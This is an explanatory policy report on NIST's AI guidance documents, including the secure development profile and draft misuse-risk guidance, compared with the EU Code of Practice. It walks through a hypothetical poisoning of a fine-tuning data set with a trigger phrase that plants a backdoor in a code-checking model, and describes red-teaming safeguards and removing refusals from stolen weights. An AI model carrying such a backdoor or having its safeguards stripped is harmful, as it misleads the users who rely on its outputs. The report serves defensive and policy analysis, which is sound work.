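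This helps developers choose who should test a model, but it helps much less with running a test for a particular danger. A developer testing for biological misuse would not learn from the appendix how long a specialist team needs, whether the team should also try a version without safeguards, or how to turn its findings into a decision on release. NIST had some reason to leave out this detail, since the order had called for separate guidelines on red-teaming and on dual-use foundation models. But NIST never finished the misuse-risk guidance, and the profile remained the most developed CBRN advice it had finalized under the order's AI RMF task.

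### The case for leaving so much open

Miller (2024), in *NIST Unveils Draft Guidance Reports Following Biden's AI Executive Order*, called the four drafts that NIST released that April "substantial but incremental". That is a fair description of the profile, which NIST intended to build on existing work. NIST tells organisations to keep using the AI RMF and its playbook, and to treat the profile's new actions as additions. The drawback is that readers need three documents to get the full advice.

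Industry groups regard the open-endedness as a strength. On 13 February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to Commerce Department officials to defend the AI RMF. According to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026), they said it gives companies a "common language" and that its voluntary, non-prescriptive approach lets one method work across states and countries. They also said that companies had already spent heavily on implementing it.

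The letter concerned the framework, not the profile in particular, and its signatories represent companies that would bear the cost of anything stricter. Still, the argument is strong for the insurer's chatbot, because a tolerable error rate depends on what the system does, and NIST could not have picked one number for insurance, translation and video games. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, where the people at risk are mostly outside the company, so the company's own tolerance for risk is a strange basis for the limit.

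### Misinformation, diversity and climate change

The Trump administration had a different complaint, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The instruction mentions only the framework, but if NIST also applied it to the profile, it would affect three of the 12 risks directly and others marginally.

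| Subject in the Action Plan | Closest risk in the profile | Actions tagged with that risk | Partial overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Information Integrity | 73 | Confabulation, which can produce misinformation by accident |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | Harmful Bias or Homogenization | 57 | Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content, which includes stereotyping |
| Climate change | Environmental Impacts | 4 | None |

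Of the 212 actions, 118 carry at least one of these tags, and some carry more than one. NIST would not have to delete all 118, because many concern watermarks, supplier contracts or the quality of test data, and would make sense under another label. The subjects also match only loosely. A model that performs worse in Welsh than in English has a fault that an engineer would want to fix whatever the government thinks of diversity programmes. The entry on environmental impacts discusses carbon emissions, including an estimate that equates the training of a single language model with 300 return flights from New York to San Francisco, but never uses the words "climate change".

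The framework itself may need fewer cuts. The profile reprints the 49 subcategories it covers, and none of them mentions misinformation. Three are obvious candidates for editing: Map 1.2, which calls for teams that "reflect demographic diversity", Measure 2.11 on fairness and bias, and Measure 2.12 on environmental impact. The associations that wrote in February understood that the department was preparing only "targeted modifications", and they asked it to preserve the framework's core structure and functions. Bias also remains a subject at NIST, where one of the task groups in the relaunched AI consortium is on the "bias and limitations of generative tools", according to FedScoop.

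The revision has been slow. In March 2026, eight months after the Action Plan, NIST still listed it as future work. In June, NIST wrote on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page that version 1.0 "is being revised", and in an August notice it still described a new version as "in progress". NIST appears not to have released a revised framework or profile by December 2026, but the August notice is the latest firm evidence, so a later release can't be ruled out completely.

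Meanwhile, NIST has kept the 2024 profile in place. In April 2026, 15 months after Biden's order was revoked, NIST's catalogue entry for the profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, still described it as written "pursuant to" the order. In June, NIST still recommended the profile on its main page about the framework. While rewriting the old framework, NIST was also planning to add another profile to it, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. It released a concept note for the new profile on 7 April and announced the plan on the same page.

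The profile also served as the scheme for a red-teaming exercise in October 2024, and Texas names it in a legal defence for companies. *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (Secure Controls Framework, 2026), published in March 2026, matches the profile's contents to the controls in the Secure Controls Framework, a private catalogue of security and privacy measures. If NIST revises the AI RMF but not the profile, these users will have a companion document that quotes a superseded version of the framework.

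## The secure development profile for AI models

The other companion document that the 2023 order called for deals with attacks on AI models during development. NIST published it in July 2024 as SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya et al., 2024). It extends the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) to training data and model weights. One of its six authors worked for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and most of the others worked for NIST.

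### Why secure coding is not enough

The SSDF is a list of practices that a software company can add to whatever development process it already uses. According to NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, the practices fall into four groups:

- *Prepare the Organization* (PO): get people, processes and technology ready for secure development.
- *Protect the Software* (PS): guard every component against tampering and unauthorised access.
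- *Produce Well-Secured Software* (PW): release software with as few vulnerabilities as possible.
- *Respond to Vulnerabilities* (RV): find the flaws that remain after release, deal with them and prevent similar ones.

Most of this assumes that a program's behaviour comes from code that someone can read, but a language model's behaviour comes largely from its weights. So a reviewer could read every line of the training software, find nothing wrong, and approve a model that had learned something harmful from its data.

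Booth and colleagues write that AI systems blur the boundary between code and data. Developers may get data sets from unknown or untrusted sources, and some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly. Users also give a model instructions in plain language, so an attacker can hide a command in ordinary-looking text.

Booth and colleagues admit that secure development practices can't fully solve the problem of tracking what goes into a model. A company can track each version of its source code and rebuild the program from it. But a model's final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised data set), and it is hard to trace everything that shaped them. The profile advises companies to apply the practices fully where they can, go as far as possible elsewhere, and document what they have not covered.

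### What NIST added

The profile contains 48 tasks grouped under 20 practices. Forty-two come from version 1.1 of the SSDF, three of them modified, and six are new.

| New task | Priority | What the organisation does |
|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | High | Continuously monitors how software runs in its development environments, looking for suspicious activity |
| PS.1.2 | High | Protects training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data from unauthorised access and changes |
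| PS.1.3 | High | Protects model weights and configuration parameters in the same way |
| PW.3.1 | High | Analyses data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering before using it |
| PW.3.2 | Medium | Tracks where its data came from and records which data has no known origin |
| PW.3.3 | Medium | Includes adversarial samples, meaning inputs designed to fool a model, in its training and testing data |

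Developers use "aligning" data to bring a model's behaviour closer to what they want. The profile's only entirely new practice, PW.3, has three tasks for confirming the integrity of data before use.

Under PS.1.1, an existing task on storing code, NIST recommends that developers allow only indirect access to model weights. For example, staff might send requests to a service that runs the model without being able to copy the weights file. NIST also suggests that developers consider preventing all human access. PS.1.3 adds continuous monitoring and further protections "proportionate" to the risk, such as encryption, approval by more than one person, and computers with no network connection. Developers of models with publicly available weights don't need to keep the weights secret, but they should still check that nobody has altered them.

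As in the Generative AI Profile, NIST lets developers set their own standard. The secure development profile does not specify which protections a frontier developer needs, or against what kind of attacker. NIST's misuse-risk guidance also covers the theft of model weights.

NIST also added advice on AI to most of the older tasks. When a company assesses threats to its software (PW.1.1), it should include poisoned data and stolen weights. When it saves a model to a file (PW.6.1), it should consider formats that make it harder to insert malicious content. It should retest a model after retraining it or adding a new source of data (PW.8.2). NIST added nothing specific to AI for ten of the 48 tasks.

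### How the entries work and who uses them

Each row of the profile's main table begins with a practice, one of its tasks and that task's priority relative to the others. NIST rated 21 tasks high, 22 medium and five low, but intended these ratings only as a starting point for organisations to set their own.

The next column lists the advice specific to AI and labels each item "R" for a recommendation, which the organisation should carry out, "C" for a consideration, which it should think about carrying out, or "N" for a note. PS.1.3.R4, for example, is the fourth recommendation under task PS.1.3. The final column cites related material in the AI RMF, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and a list of the top ten vulnerabilities in language-model applications from OWASP, a software security organisation.

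The table has no column of examples showing how to carry out each task. NIST said it was considering adding one in a future version, and described the existing recommendations as covering the "what", not the "how". The SSDF has such examples, and NIST tells readers not to use the profile without the SSDF.

NIST wrote the profile for three audiences. *AI model producers* develop their own generative AI or dual-use foundation models, *AI system producers* build software on top of such models, and *AI system acquirers* buy those systems. If a hospital buys a note-taking tool from a small company that uses a large developer's model, all three share responsibility for keeping it secure. The hospital can cite the profile's task numbers in a contract to specify who is responsible for each task and how each supplier will confirm that it has completed its tasks.

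A company can belong to more than one audience. NIST counts fine-tuning as model development, so the small company would take on the data tasks if it fine-tuned the model on medical notes. The profile doesn't cover running the finished system. It also excludes risks other than cybersecurity, although NIST included bias among the things to look for in training data.

### A poisoned data set

Suppose a software company fine-tunes an openly available language model to check code for security flaws. It downloads a public collection of 50,000 code samples, each labelled "safe" or "unsafe". An attacker has contributed 300 of them. Each of the 300 has a serious flaw, a "safe" label, and the same odd phrase in a comment (a note in the code that the computer ignores). The attacker hopes the model will learn to approve flawed code whenever that phrase appears. These numbers are invented.

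The company can first catch the problem when it obtains the data. PW.4.4 covers components from outside suppliers, and the profile explicitly includes fine-tuning data sets among them. The company checks the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. The hash matches the one on the publisher's website. The match shows only that nobody has changed the file since the publisher computed the hash, and the attacker's samples were already in the file by then.

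Tracing the samples' origins under PW.3.2 is more useful. The company finds that 4,000 of them, including the 300, came from accounts that nobody can identify. NIST acknowledges that companies can't always establish where data came from, and calls for a record of what is unknown. It doesn't tell them to discard such data. A cautious company would drop the 4,000 samples, but one short of data might keep them.

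PW.3.1 is the main defence. NIST's suggested methods include anomaly detection, filtering and having a person examine the data. The company could search samples labelled "safe" for phrases that appear unusually often, which might expose the strange comment. It could also run an ordinary security scanner over those samples and investigate any it flags. Reading samples at random would work less well, because a batch of 500 would contain three poisoned ones on average, and a reviewer might mistake those for labelling errors.

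If the company misses the poisoned samples at this stage, its later checks may not help much. PS.1.2 protects the stored data from changes, so it would help against an intruder who edited the collection after the company approved it, and the monitoring in PO.5.3 might catch the same intruder. But here the company itself loads the poisoned file, in what looks like a normal fine-tuning run.

The company then tests the new model under PW.8.2. The model does well because none of the test samples contains the attacker's phrase. PW.7.2 recommends scanning all models for "backdoors", hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off, but NIST does not name a scanning method or say how reliable one would have to be. Adversarial samples (PW.3.3) would help only if they resembled this attack.

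Suppose a customer reports that the model approved obviously dangerous code. The company investigates (RV.1.1), returns to an earlier version of the model (RV.2.2), and then searches the fine-tuning data for the cause (RV.3.1). These steps depend on the company having kept the earlier version and the data. Yet NIST gave archiving each release (PS.3.1) a low priority and made storing the data only a consideration, to follow "if feasible", perhaps because very large data sets are expensive to store. Storing a fine-tuning set of 50,000 samples would cost very little, and a company in this position should treat both archiving releases and storing the data as essential.

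The profile gives the company several chances to stop the attack, including by checking the data, which a developer used to conventional software might not have thought to do. But it doesn't specify how much analysis is enough under PW.3.1, the task most likely to stop the attack.

### Still final after the revocation

NIST held a workshop on the subject in January 2024 and took comments on the April draft by Booth and colleagues until 2 June. In March 2026, NIST still listed the final version as "Final" among its SSDF publications. It also presents the profile as finalised guidance on its general SSDF page, which it updated that April. In its catalogue entry, NIST still says it wrote the profile to support the 2023 order.

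The profile also kept its legal basis after the revocation, because NIST issued it under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which makes the agency responsible for security standards and guidelines for most federal information systems. The profile uses the 2023 order's term "dual-use foundation model" to define its first audience, but its glossary reprints the definition, so readers do not need the revoked order to understand the term.

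### Executive Order 14306 and the SSDF update

NIST released a draft of the SSDF in June 2019 and the first version in April 2020, both during Trump's first term. Version 1.1 followed in February 2022. In January 2025, days before leaving office, Biden signed a cybersecurity order that gave NIST more work on the framework, including a new consortium with industry to show how companies can put it into practice.

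Trump amended rather than revoked that order on 6 June 2025, through Executive Order 14306. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025) describes the change as fixing "problematic elements" of earlier orders while advancing secure software development. He kept the consortium, which has since produced draft guidelines with 14 industry partners, according to ExecutiveGov. He also ordered NIST to publish a preliminary update to the SSDF by 1 December 2025 and to complete a further step within 120 days of that publication (Federal Register, 2025), which GovWin's *Trump's Cybersecurity Order Adjusts Requirements for Software, AI and Other Technologies* identifies as the final version.

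NIST released the preliminary update on 17 December, just over two weeks late, as *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, by Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025). The authors cite Trump's order as the reason for the revision. They propose two new practices:

- PO.6, with three tasks, under which organisations plan and carry out continuous improvements to their security processes.
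- PS.4, with four tasks, under which they test software updates and deliver them reliably, preferably leaving customers in control of when to install them.

The draft also has new examples for several existing tasks. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST's slides on the update gave 31 March as the target for a final version. That version doesn't seem to have appeared. In May, the December draft was still the only item in the news about the order on NIST's computer security site. There is little evidence from later in the year, so NIST may have finished the update since.

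There is no sign that NIST is revising the AI profile at the same time. Neither the slides nor the list of future plans on the SSDF page mentions a revision. Trump's order strengthened the framework underlying the profile but did not require changes to the profile itself. NIST's *Executive Order 14306* (2025), a summary of the agency's duties, lists only one AI task, which is to make existing data sets for cyber defence research available to academics.

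NIST built the profile on version 1.1, so it has no AI advice for the two proposed practices. The gap matters particularly for PS.4, because a developer that replaces the model behind an online service can suddenly change how a customer's product behaves. The customer may want to test the new model first or stay on the old one.

Even so, the administration treated this work differently from NIST's other guidance for AI developers. It told NIST to remove subjects from the AI RMF and did not instruct it to finish the misuse-risk guidance. For software security, Trump continued tasks that Biden had set and gave NIST deadlines for them. His order kept the guidance but, according to GovWin, dropped a planned contract rule that would have enforced it by requiring federal software suppliers to prove they followed the SSDF.

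## The draft guidance on misuse of dual-use foundation models

NIST's draft AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, covers people who use a model to harm others, for example by asking it for help with a biological weapon. Attacks on the models themselves are covered in the secure development profile. NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute published two drafts of AI 800-1, the first on 26 July 2024 and the second on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the 2023 order.

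Both drafts cover only deliberate misuse, including for weapons, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images of real people. They don't cover accidents, or small specialised models that people could also misuse. The guidance is voluntary, and the institute wrote it mainly for the company that first develops a model.

### Seven objectives and the records behind them

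The second draft has seven objectives and 20 practices for meeting them. Each practice has recommendations on how to carry it out and examples of records that could show a developer did so. Developers can use a different practice if they keep similar records and explain why their method works at least as well.

| Objective | Practices | Records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Forecast the model's capabilities (1.1); describe who might misuse it and how (1.2); assess each risk (1.3) | Models used for comparison; list of threats and plan for updating it; a risk assessment for each threat; past predictions compared with what happened |
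| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Match expected capabilities to protective measures (2.1); plan the resources and timing (2.2) | Criteria for choosing the measures; the case that they are adequate; steps to take if they are not |
| 3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary | Assess the risk of theft or intrusion (3.1); maintain sufficient security (3.2) | Evidence on the risk, including results of simulated break-ins; summary of security measures |
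| 4. Measure misuse risk | Test dangerous capabilities (4.1); red-team the safeguards (4.2) | Test tasks, results and reproducible methods; how the tests relate to real misuse; each red team's goal, expertise, resources, access and success |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment | Add safeguards (5.1); assess the remaining risk (5.2); choose how to deploy the model, or delay it (5.3) | Safeguards and evidence that they work; access and risk for each deployment; the basis for accepting the risk |
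| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Monitor (6.1); respond to incidents (6.2); take reports (6.3); protect outside researchers (6.4); pay for reports of flaws (6.5) | Monitoring methods; response process; reporting and disclosure policies; legal protections for researchers; terms of the rewards |
| 7. Disclose risk management practices | Publish transparency reports (7.1); share details with others in the industry (7.2); report incidents (7.3) | The public report; who receives further information; the incident reporting process |

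### Forecasting a model before training it

Security and safeguards may take months to build, so Practice 1.1 calls for developers to estimate a model's capabilities before it exists, based on "proxy models". These are models already in use that are likely to have similar capabilities.

The developer gathers evidence on how often people have misused the proxies, how useful the proxies are for dangerous tasks, and how well their safeguards have worked. It then estimates how the planned model will differ, considering factors such as the resources available to build it, and records how uncertain the estimate is. The developer can also learn from less similar models, and should give priority to testing the new model for any risk that a weaker one already presents. If the estimate is uncertain and the model might need stronger protection, the developer should consider testing it more often during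 development and planning more safeguards than it expects to need.

Relying on a proxy model works best when the new model is a modest improvement on an existing one. A company building something well beyond any deployed model has no close proxy, and a mistake could matter most in that case. The institute acknowledges that a model's size, training data and computing power predict dangerous capabilities only imprecisely. One of its suggested records compares earlier risk predictions with what the proxy models did in real use, which would at least show over time how good a company's forecasts are.

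Under practice 1.2, the developer turns its forecast into "threat profiles". Each describes an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker would have to complete, which of those tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. One capability may need several profiles because, for example, a criminal gang and a foreign government would use automatic discovery of software flaws differently.

### Marginal risk

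The developer then assesses each profile's marginal risk, which is the risk that the model adds to what attackers could already do with other tools, including existing AI models. For a rare and severe event, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests a calculation that amounts to:

marginal risk = impact × (likelihood with the model − likelihood without it)

That is hard to apply to common crimes such as online fraud, because nobody can estimate the likelihood of each attack separately. In its appendix on cyber risk, the institute therefore starts with the total harm a type of attack already causes and estimates how much a model would increase it.

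The draft guidance gives an example in which a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. An attack that used to take 100 hours now takes 80, so the attacker can carry out 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25 times as many. If each does as much damage as before, total harm rises to 1.25 times the baseline, and the marginal risk is 0.25 times the baseline. The institute cautions that real cases are unlikely to be this simple. The extra targets may be harder to break into, which would reduce the effect, or quicker attacks may attract more criminals, which would increase it. A model could also make each attack more likely to succeed or let less skilled people attempt one.

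Measuring risk this way is useful because a model that only repeats what is in a library book adds little danger, and withholding it would prevent little harm. The calculation also makes developers consider obstacles that a model can't remove, such as controls on dangerous materials.

But the baseline for marginal risk changes as new models are released. Suppose novices using existing tools succeed at some dangerous task 10% of the time, and three companies then release models in turn, each raising the success rate by five percentage points. Each company can honestly report a marginal risk of five points, but the success rate has risen from 10% to 25%. The institute tells developers to update their estimates as the wider world changes, but it doesn't set a fixed starting date for measuring the increase. A developer could address this by also reporting the total increase since before any of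 these models existed.

### Planning safeguards and protecting the weights

Under objective 2, the developer decides which measures each expected capability would require. The institute's examples include removing dangerous material from training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, blocking suspicious users and releasing the model in stages. The plan should also cover what happens if testing shows these measures are inadequate.

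Some safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. A thief with a copy of the weights could ignore the company's account checks and fine-tune the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Objective 3 therefore covers break-ins and dishonest employees, with measures such as limiting access to the weights and requiring two people to approve that access. The institute advises companies to develop a model that relies on confidentiality to prevent misuse only when they have sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access. If that risk rises, they should adjust or halt development until it is under control.

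The security a company needs depends on the likely attacker. The appendix on chemical and biological risk suggests that a company may not need the highest level of protection for its weights unless it has identified a threat from sophisticated, well-resourced groups. The cyber appendix recommends that companies consider whether their security would stop the attackers they have identified, potentially including foreign governments, because people who want to use a model for hacking may well be able to hack the company.

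### Measuring what a model can do

For objective 4, the institute suggests starting with quick automated tests. If a model does badly on tasks easier than the real misuse, the developer has some evidence that the model isn't dangerous. If it does well or the result is unclear, the developer should move on to slower, more realistic tests. Testers should also try to get the best performance from the model by improving the prompts, adding software tools or fine-tuning it, because an attacker could do the same.

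An appendix new to the second draft describes how closely a test can match real misuse:

- the same kind of task that an attacker would carry out, such as an authorised attempt to break into a real computer system;
- a safe substitute that needs the same skills, such as work with a harmless biological agent;
- one difficult step in a longer process;
- a different task that calls for similar skills;
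- a task that experts consider easier than the real one.

The last kind of test has become less useful for biology. The appendix on chemical and biological risk notes that leading models often match human experts on the simpler tasks, so these tests can no longer rule out much.

The same appendix suggests that companies with limited resources compare their model with one that others have already studied. In its example, laboratory studies have found that model A gives people enough help with making a virus to cause concern. A developer finds that its own model B scores much lower on questions about laboratory work, and concludes that B's risk is manageable. As written, the conclusion doesn't follow, because B could be far weaker than A and still be dangerous. The reasoning would be sounder if the studies had found A's risk acceptable.

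Practice 4.2 is about testing the safeguards rather than the model's abilities. A red team tries to achieve a specific harmful goal, or a safe substitute for it, with as much information as a real attacker would have. If the team has less time or expertise than the attacker, the developer can compensate by giving it more access or dividing the task into parts. The institute also suggests waiving terms of service that would forbid the tests.

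### Tying release to the company's own limit

Objective 5 covers the decision to release a model. The developer adds its safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and considers changing or delaying the release if that risk is too high. The institute also suggests leaving a "margin of safety" because attackers will keep finding new ways around safeguards after release. The margin should be larger for more severe or less certain risks.

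"Too high" means higher than the company's own "risk tolerances". The first draft was more explicit, recommending a risk threshold for each threat profile. Neither draft suggests a number. Developers may consider legal duties and weigh the model's benefits against the danger, and may revise their tolerance if they come to expect greater benefits. A company that expects large profits from a model therefore has an incentive to accept more risk.

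The records provide a partial check on this. Under practice 5.3, a developer records why it judged the risk to be within its tolerances, and an outsider who saw that explanation could compare it with the test results. But the second draft, unlike the first, does not list the limits themselves among the records to keep, and an outsider would need to know them to judge whether the developer had kept to them.

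### After release

Monitoring under objective 6 can start with automated scans and use human reviewers only for suspicious cases, which saves money and protects privacy. The developer should plan its response to incidents and consider rehearsing it. It should also promise not to sue outside researchers or restrict their accounts if they look for flaws in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. Researchers need these promises because they may have to break the developer's ordinary terms of use to test a safeguard.

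The transparency reports under objective 7 should cover test methods and results, safeguards, relevant information about training data, and how the company makes release decisions. The institute accepts that companies may withhold information that would help an attacker. For chemical and biological risks, it suggests that companies could publish their general method but may need to restrict detailed threat scenarios to a small group.

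### An example with a novice in a laboratory

Suppose a company plans a general-purpose model that can look at a photograph of an experiment and suggest what went wrong.

The company uses its previous model as the proxy. Students have found that model useful for routine laboratory work, but it often misreads photographs. The company expects its new model to be better but isn't sure by how much, so it plans frequent tests during training. Its main threat profile is a lone attacker with little scientific training. The new model might supply some of the practical knowledge this person lacks, but the attacker would still need a laboratory.

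To measure the difference, the company runs an uplift study. It recruits 100 novices and randomly assigns them to two groups of 50. All of them attempt a procedure on a harmless organism that takes similar skills to the dangerous work. One group has the internet and existing tools, and the other also has the new model without its safeguards. Five people (10%) succeed in the first group and 12 (24%) in the second, so the model has raised the success rate by 14 percentage points.

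With so few people, that result is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 28 points, so the model might make no difference or might nearly quadruple the success rate. The institute recommends using samples large enough to rule out a worrying effect and being cautious when results conflict. It also suggests examining the best performers closely, because a small average improvement can mask large gains by a few people.

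The laboratory procedure is only one stage of an attack. If an attacker has a 1% chance of completing all the other stages, with or without the model, then the model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds from 1 in 1,000 (10% × 1%) to 2.4 in 1,000 (24% × 1%). The marginal risk is 1.4 additional successful attacks per 1,000 attempts, multiplied by the harm each would do. To estimate the yearly risk, the company would also need to know how many people might try an attack, and whether the model would lead more people to try. The institute expects government agencies to help with information about attackers, since companies have little of it.

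The company then adds safeguards, and a red team posing as novices gets past them in one try out of five. The marginal risk falls to about 0.3 per 1,000 attempts. If the company has set its limit at 0.5, it can release the model. A competitor with the same evidence and a limit of 0.1 would have to delay or restrict the release. For laboratory assistance, the institute suggests checking users' identities and institutional affiliations and monitoring those users more closely.

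The first company's decision also depends on its margin of safety. If it uses the upper end of the confidence interval, the risk with safeguards is nearly 0.6 per 1,000, which is above its limit. If it wants to publish the model's weights, it would have to compare the original 1.4 per 1,000 with its limit, because users could remove the safeguards.

### What changed between the two drafts

The second draft is about three times as long as the first. In *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NIST attributes the changes partly to comments from more than 70 experts. Most of the added length is in three new appendices on evaluation methods, chemical and biological risk, and cyber risk. They give developers much more practical help than the first draft or the Generative AI Profile, including advice on choosing participants for an uplift study and on which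 software tools to give a model during a hacking test.

The institute also gave a larger role to marginal risk, the additional or new risk that a model introduces. The first draft already told developers to compare a model with other resources available to an attacker. The second draft limits the scope of the guidance to marginal risk.

The institute accepted that some practices would not suit models with openly available weights. The words "if necessary" in objective 3 are relevant to these models, since a company has little reason to guard weights from theft after publishing them. The second draft suggests first offering such a model through a controlled online service to see how people use it, and working with hosting platforms to deal with versions that others have altered for misuse. It still warns that a developer can do very little to recall weights once they are widely available.

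A new section covers the rest of the supply chain. Cloud companies can help protect weights, hosting platforms and app stores can set terms of service and watch for misuse, and companies that adapt a model can add safeguards suited to their product. The draft also advises outside evaluators, academics, government agencies and the public.

NIST's announcement does not mention another set of changes, which made the advice less demanding:

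| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set a threshold for each threat profile | Consider the organisation's "risk tolerances" |
| Red teams | Rely on outside experts who are independent of the developer | Choose people who can do the task, with independence as one factor |
| Release | Go ahead only if the company has managed the risk adequately; otherwise change, delay or cancel | If the company can't manage the risk adequately, decide whether to change or delay |
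| If safeguards are not enough | Consider not developing the model at all | Consider delaying development |
| Sharing details of risk management | Choose independent recipients who can expose failings publicly | Share with other companies, "as appropriate", to advance safety science |

Some of these changes may reflect practical concerns, since a small developer might struggle to hire an independent red team for every model. But all of them reduce outside scrutiny or give the company more discretion. The second draft has far more detail on how to measure risk, but it recommends less for developers to do after they measure it.

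### What the commenters wanted

NIST did not say which comments led to which changes, so the links between them are mostly inferences from the text.

Open-model developers seem to have been satisfied. The AI Alliance, which represents them, sent a detailed response to the first draft in September 2024 and later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The new material on open models and the greater emphasis on marginal risk are consistent with that claim.

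Industry associations wanted the institute to set more modest expectations of what developers could do. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) represents nearly 400 companies, according to its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). In a summary of its comments, SIIA proposed labelling practices "aspirational" if they lacked technical guidance, and objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike. The institute did not adopt the label, but it added a footnote conceding that the state of the science could make some objectives hard to achieve in full. It also wrote that practices may vary with a developer's size and resources.

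*Civil-liberties groups* got some of what they asked for. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) had argued that the whole supply chain shares responsibility for managing risk. It welcomed the new section on the subject and called the second draft "a marked improvement" in CDT's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. It then asked for three more changes:

- Developers should consult independent experts throughout the process, including social scientists who study how attackers behave.
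- The institute should explain whom each record is for, because vague documents often help nobody.
- Companies should monitor misuse without reading users' conversations indiscriminately.

The first request would have partly restored the advice on red-team independence that the institute had removed. Adopting any of the three would have required another version of the guidance.

Safety researchers made the most detailed proposals. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues argued against basing release decisions solely on estimates of how likely and severe a harm is. They wanted the guidance to include thresholds based on what a model can do and the safeguards required at each level. They also wanted developers of the most capable models to write a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular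 use.

The institute partly adopted the suggestions by Schuett and colleagues. It dropped the practice of setting risk thresholds and told developers to match capabilities to safeguards, but it did not define any capability levels. It asked for evidence that the safeguards were adequate, but not for a full safety case. The second draft also includes two of their smaller suggestions, physical security and references to the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024 and to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers.

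They had less success in changing which models the guidance covers. They estimated that developers had released at least 180 models of roughly the size and type in the 2023 order's definition, and they considered few if any of these seriously dangerous. They suggested naming some models that would probably qualify, such as any trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The institute kept the order's definition and added no such test.

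Proposals from two other research groups also had mixed results. IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* proposed rearranging the objectives to follow a model's life, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The AI Safety Institute kept the original order but added a diagram linking the objectives to stages of the AI lifecycle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) called for future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The second draft still excluded accidents. It also removed "deception and obfuscation" from its introductory list of misuses, although both terms remain in the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

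### Still a draft in March 2026

Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, almost two months after the revocation. In March 2026, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page still listed the document as a second public draft, with an invitation to comment by the old deadline. NIST had last updated the page on 17 January 2025, and it still used the name "U.S. AI Safety Institute", which the government had dropped in June 2025. Because the page was out of date, the listing is weak evidence that anyone at NIST still intended to finish the draft, though it is good evidence that NIST had not taken the draft down.

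The page doesn't cover anything after March 2026, so NIST could since have issued a final version, a replacement or a notice of withdrawal. NIST's later draft on automated evaluations, AI 800-2, overlaps with objective 4 but is a separate document.

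## The misuse-risk guidance compared with the EU Code of Practice

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, six months after the second US draft on misuse risk. Both are voluntary, but the Code is backed by a binding law, the EU's AI Act. A company that doesn't sign the Code must show in another way that it meets the Act's requirements, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to meet them.

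### Who wrote the Code and which models it covers

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a company that supplies a versatile model to the EU market. The Safety and Security chapter, the counterpart to the US draft, covers only the most advanced models, which pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". It describes one way for their providers to meet the extra duties set by Article 55 of the Act.

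Nine independent experts led the drafting of the chapter, which appeared as *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the three working groups. They spent nine months on the text and revised it several times after comments from companies, civil-society groups and other experts. The Commission and the AI Board have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. But following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could still find a signatory in breach.

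The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs said they had written the chapter for about five to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider updating the threshold or giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

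The US draft sets no computing threshold, although the 2023 order used one for its separate reporting rule. A developer may therefore have to test its model's capabilities to learn whether the guidance applies. A computing threshold is cruder, but a company can usually tell in advance whether its model will cross it. Neither the US draft nor the EU Code covers small models built only for biology.

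### Signatories and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

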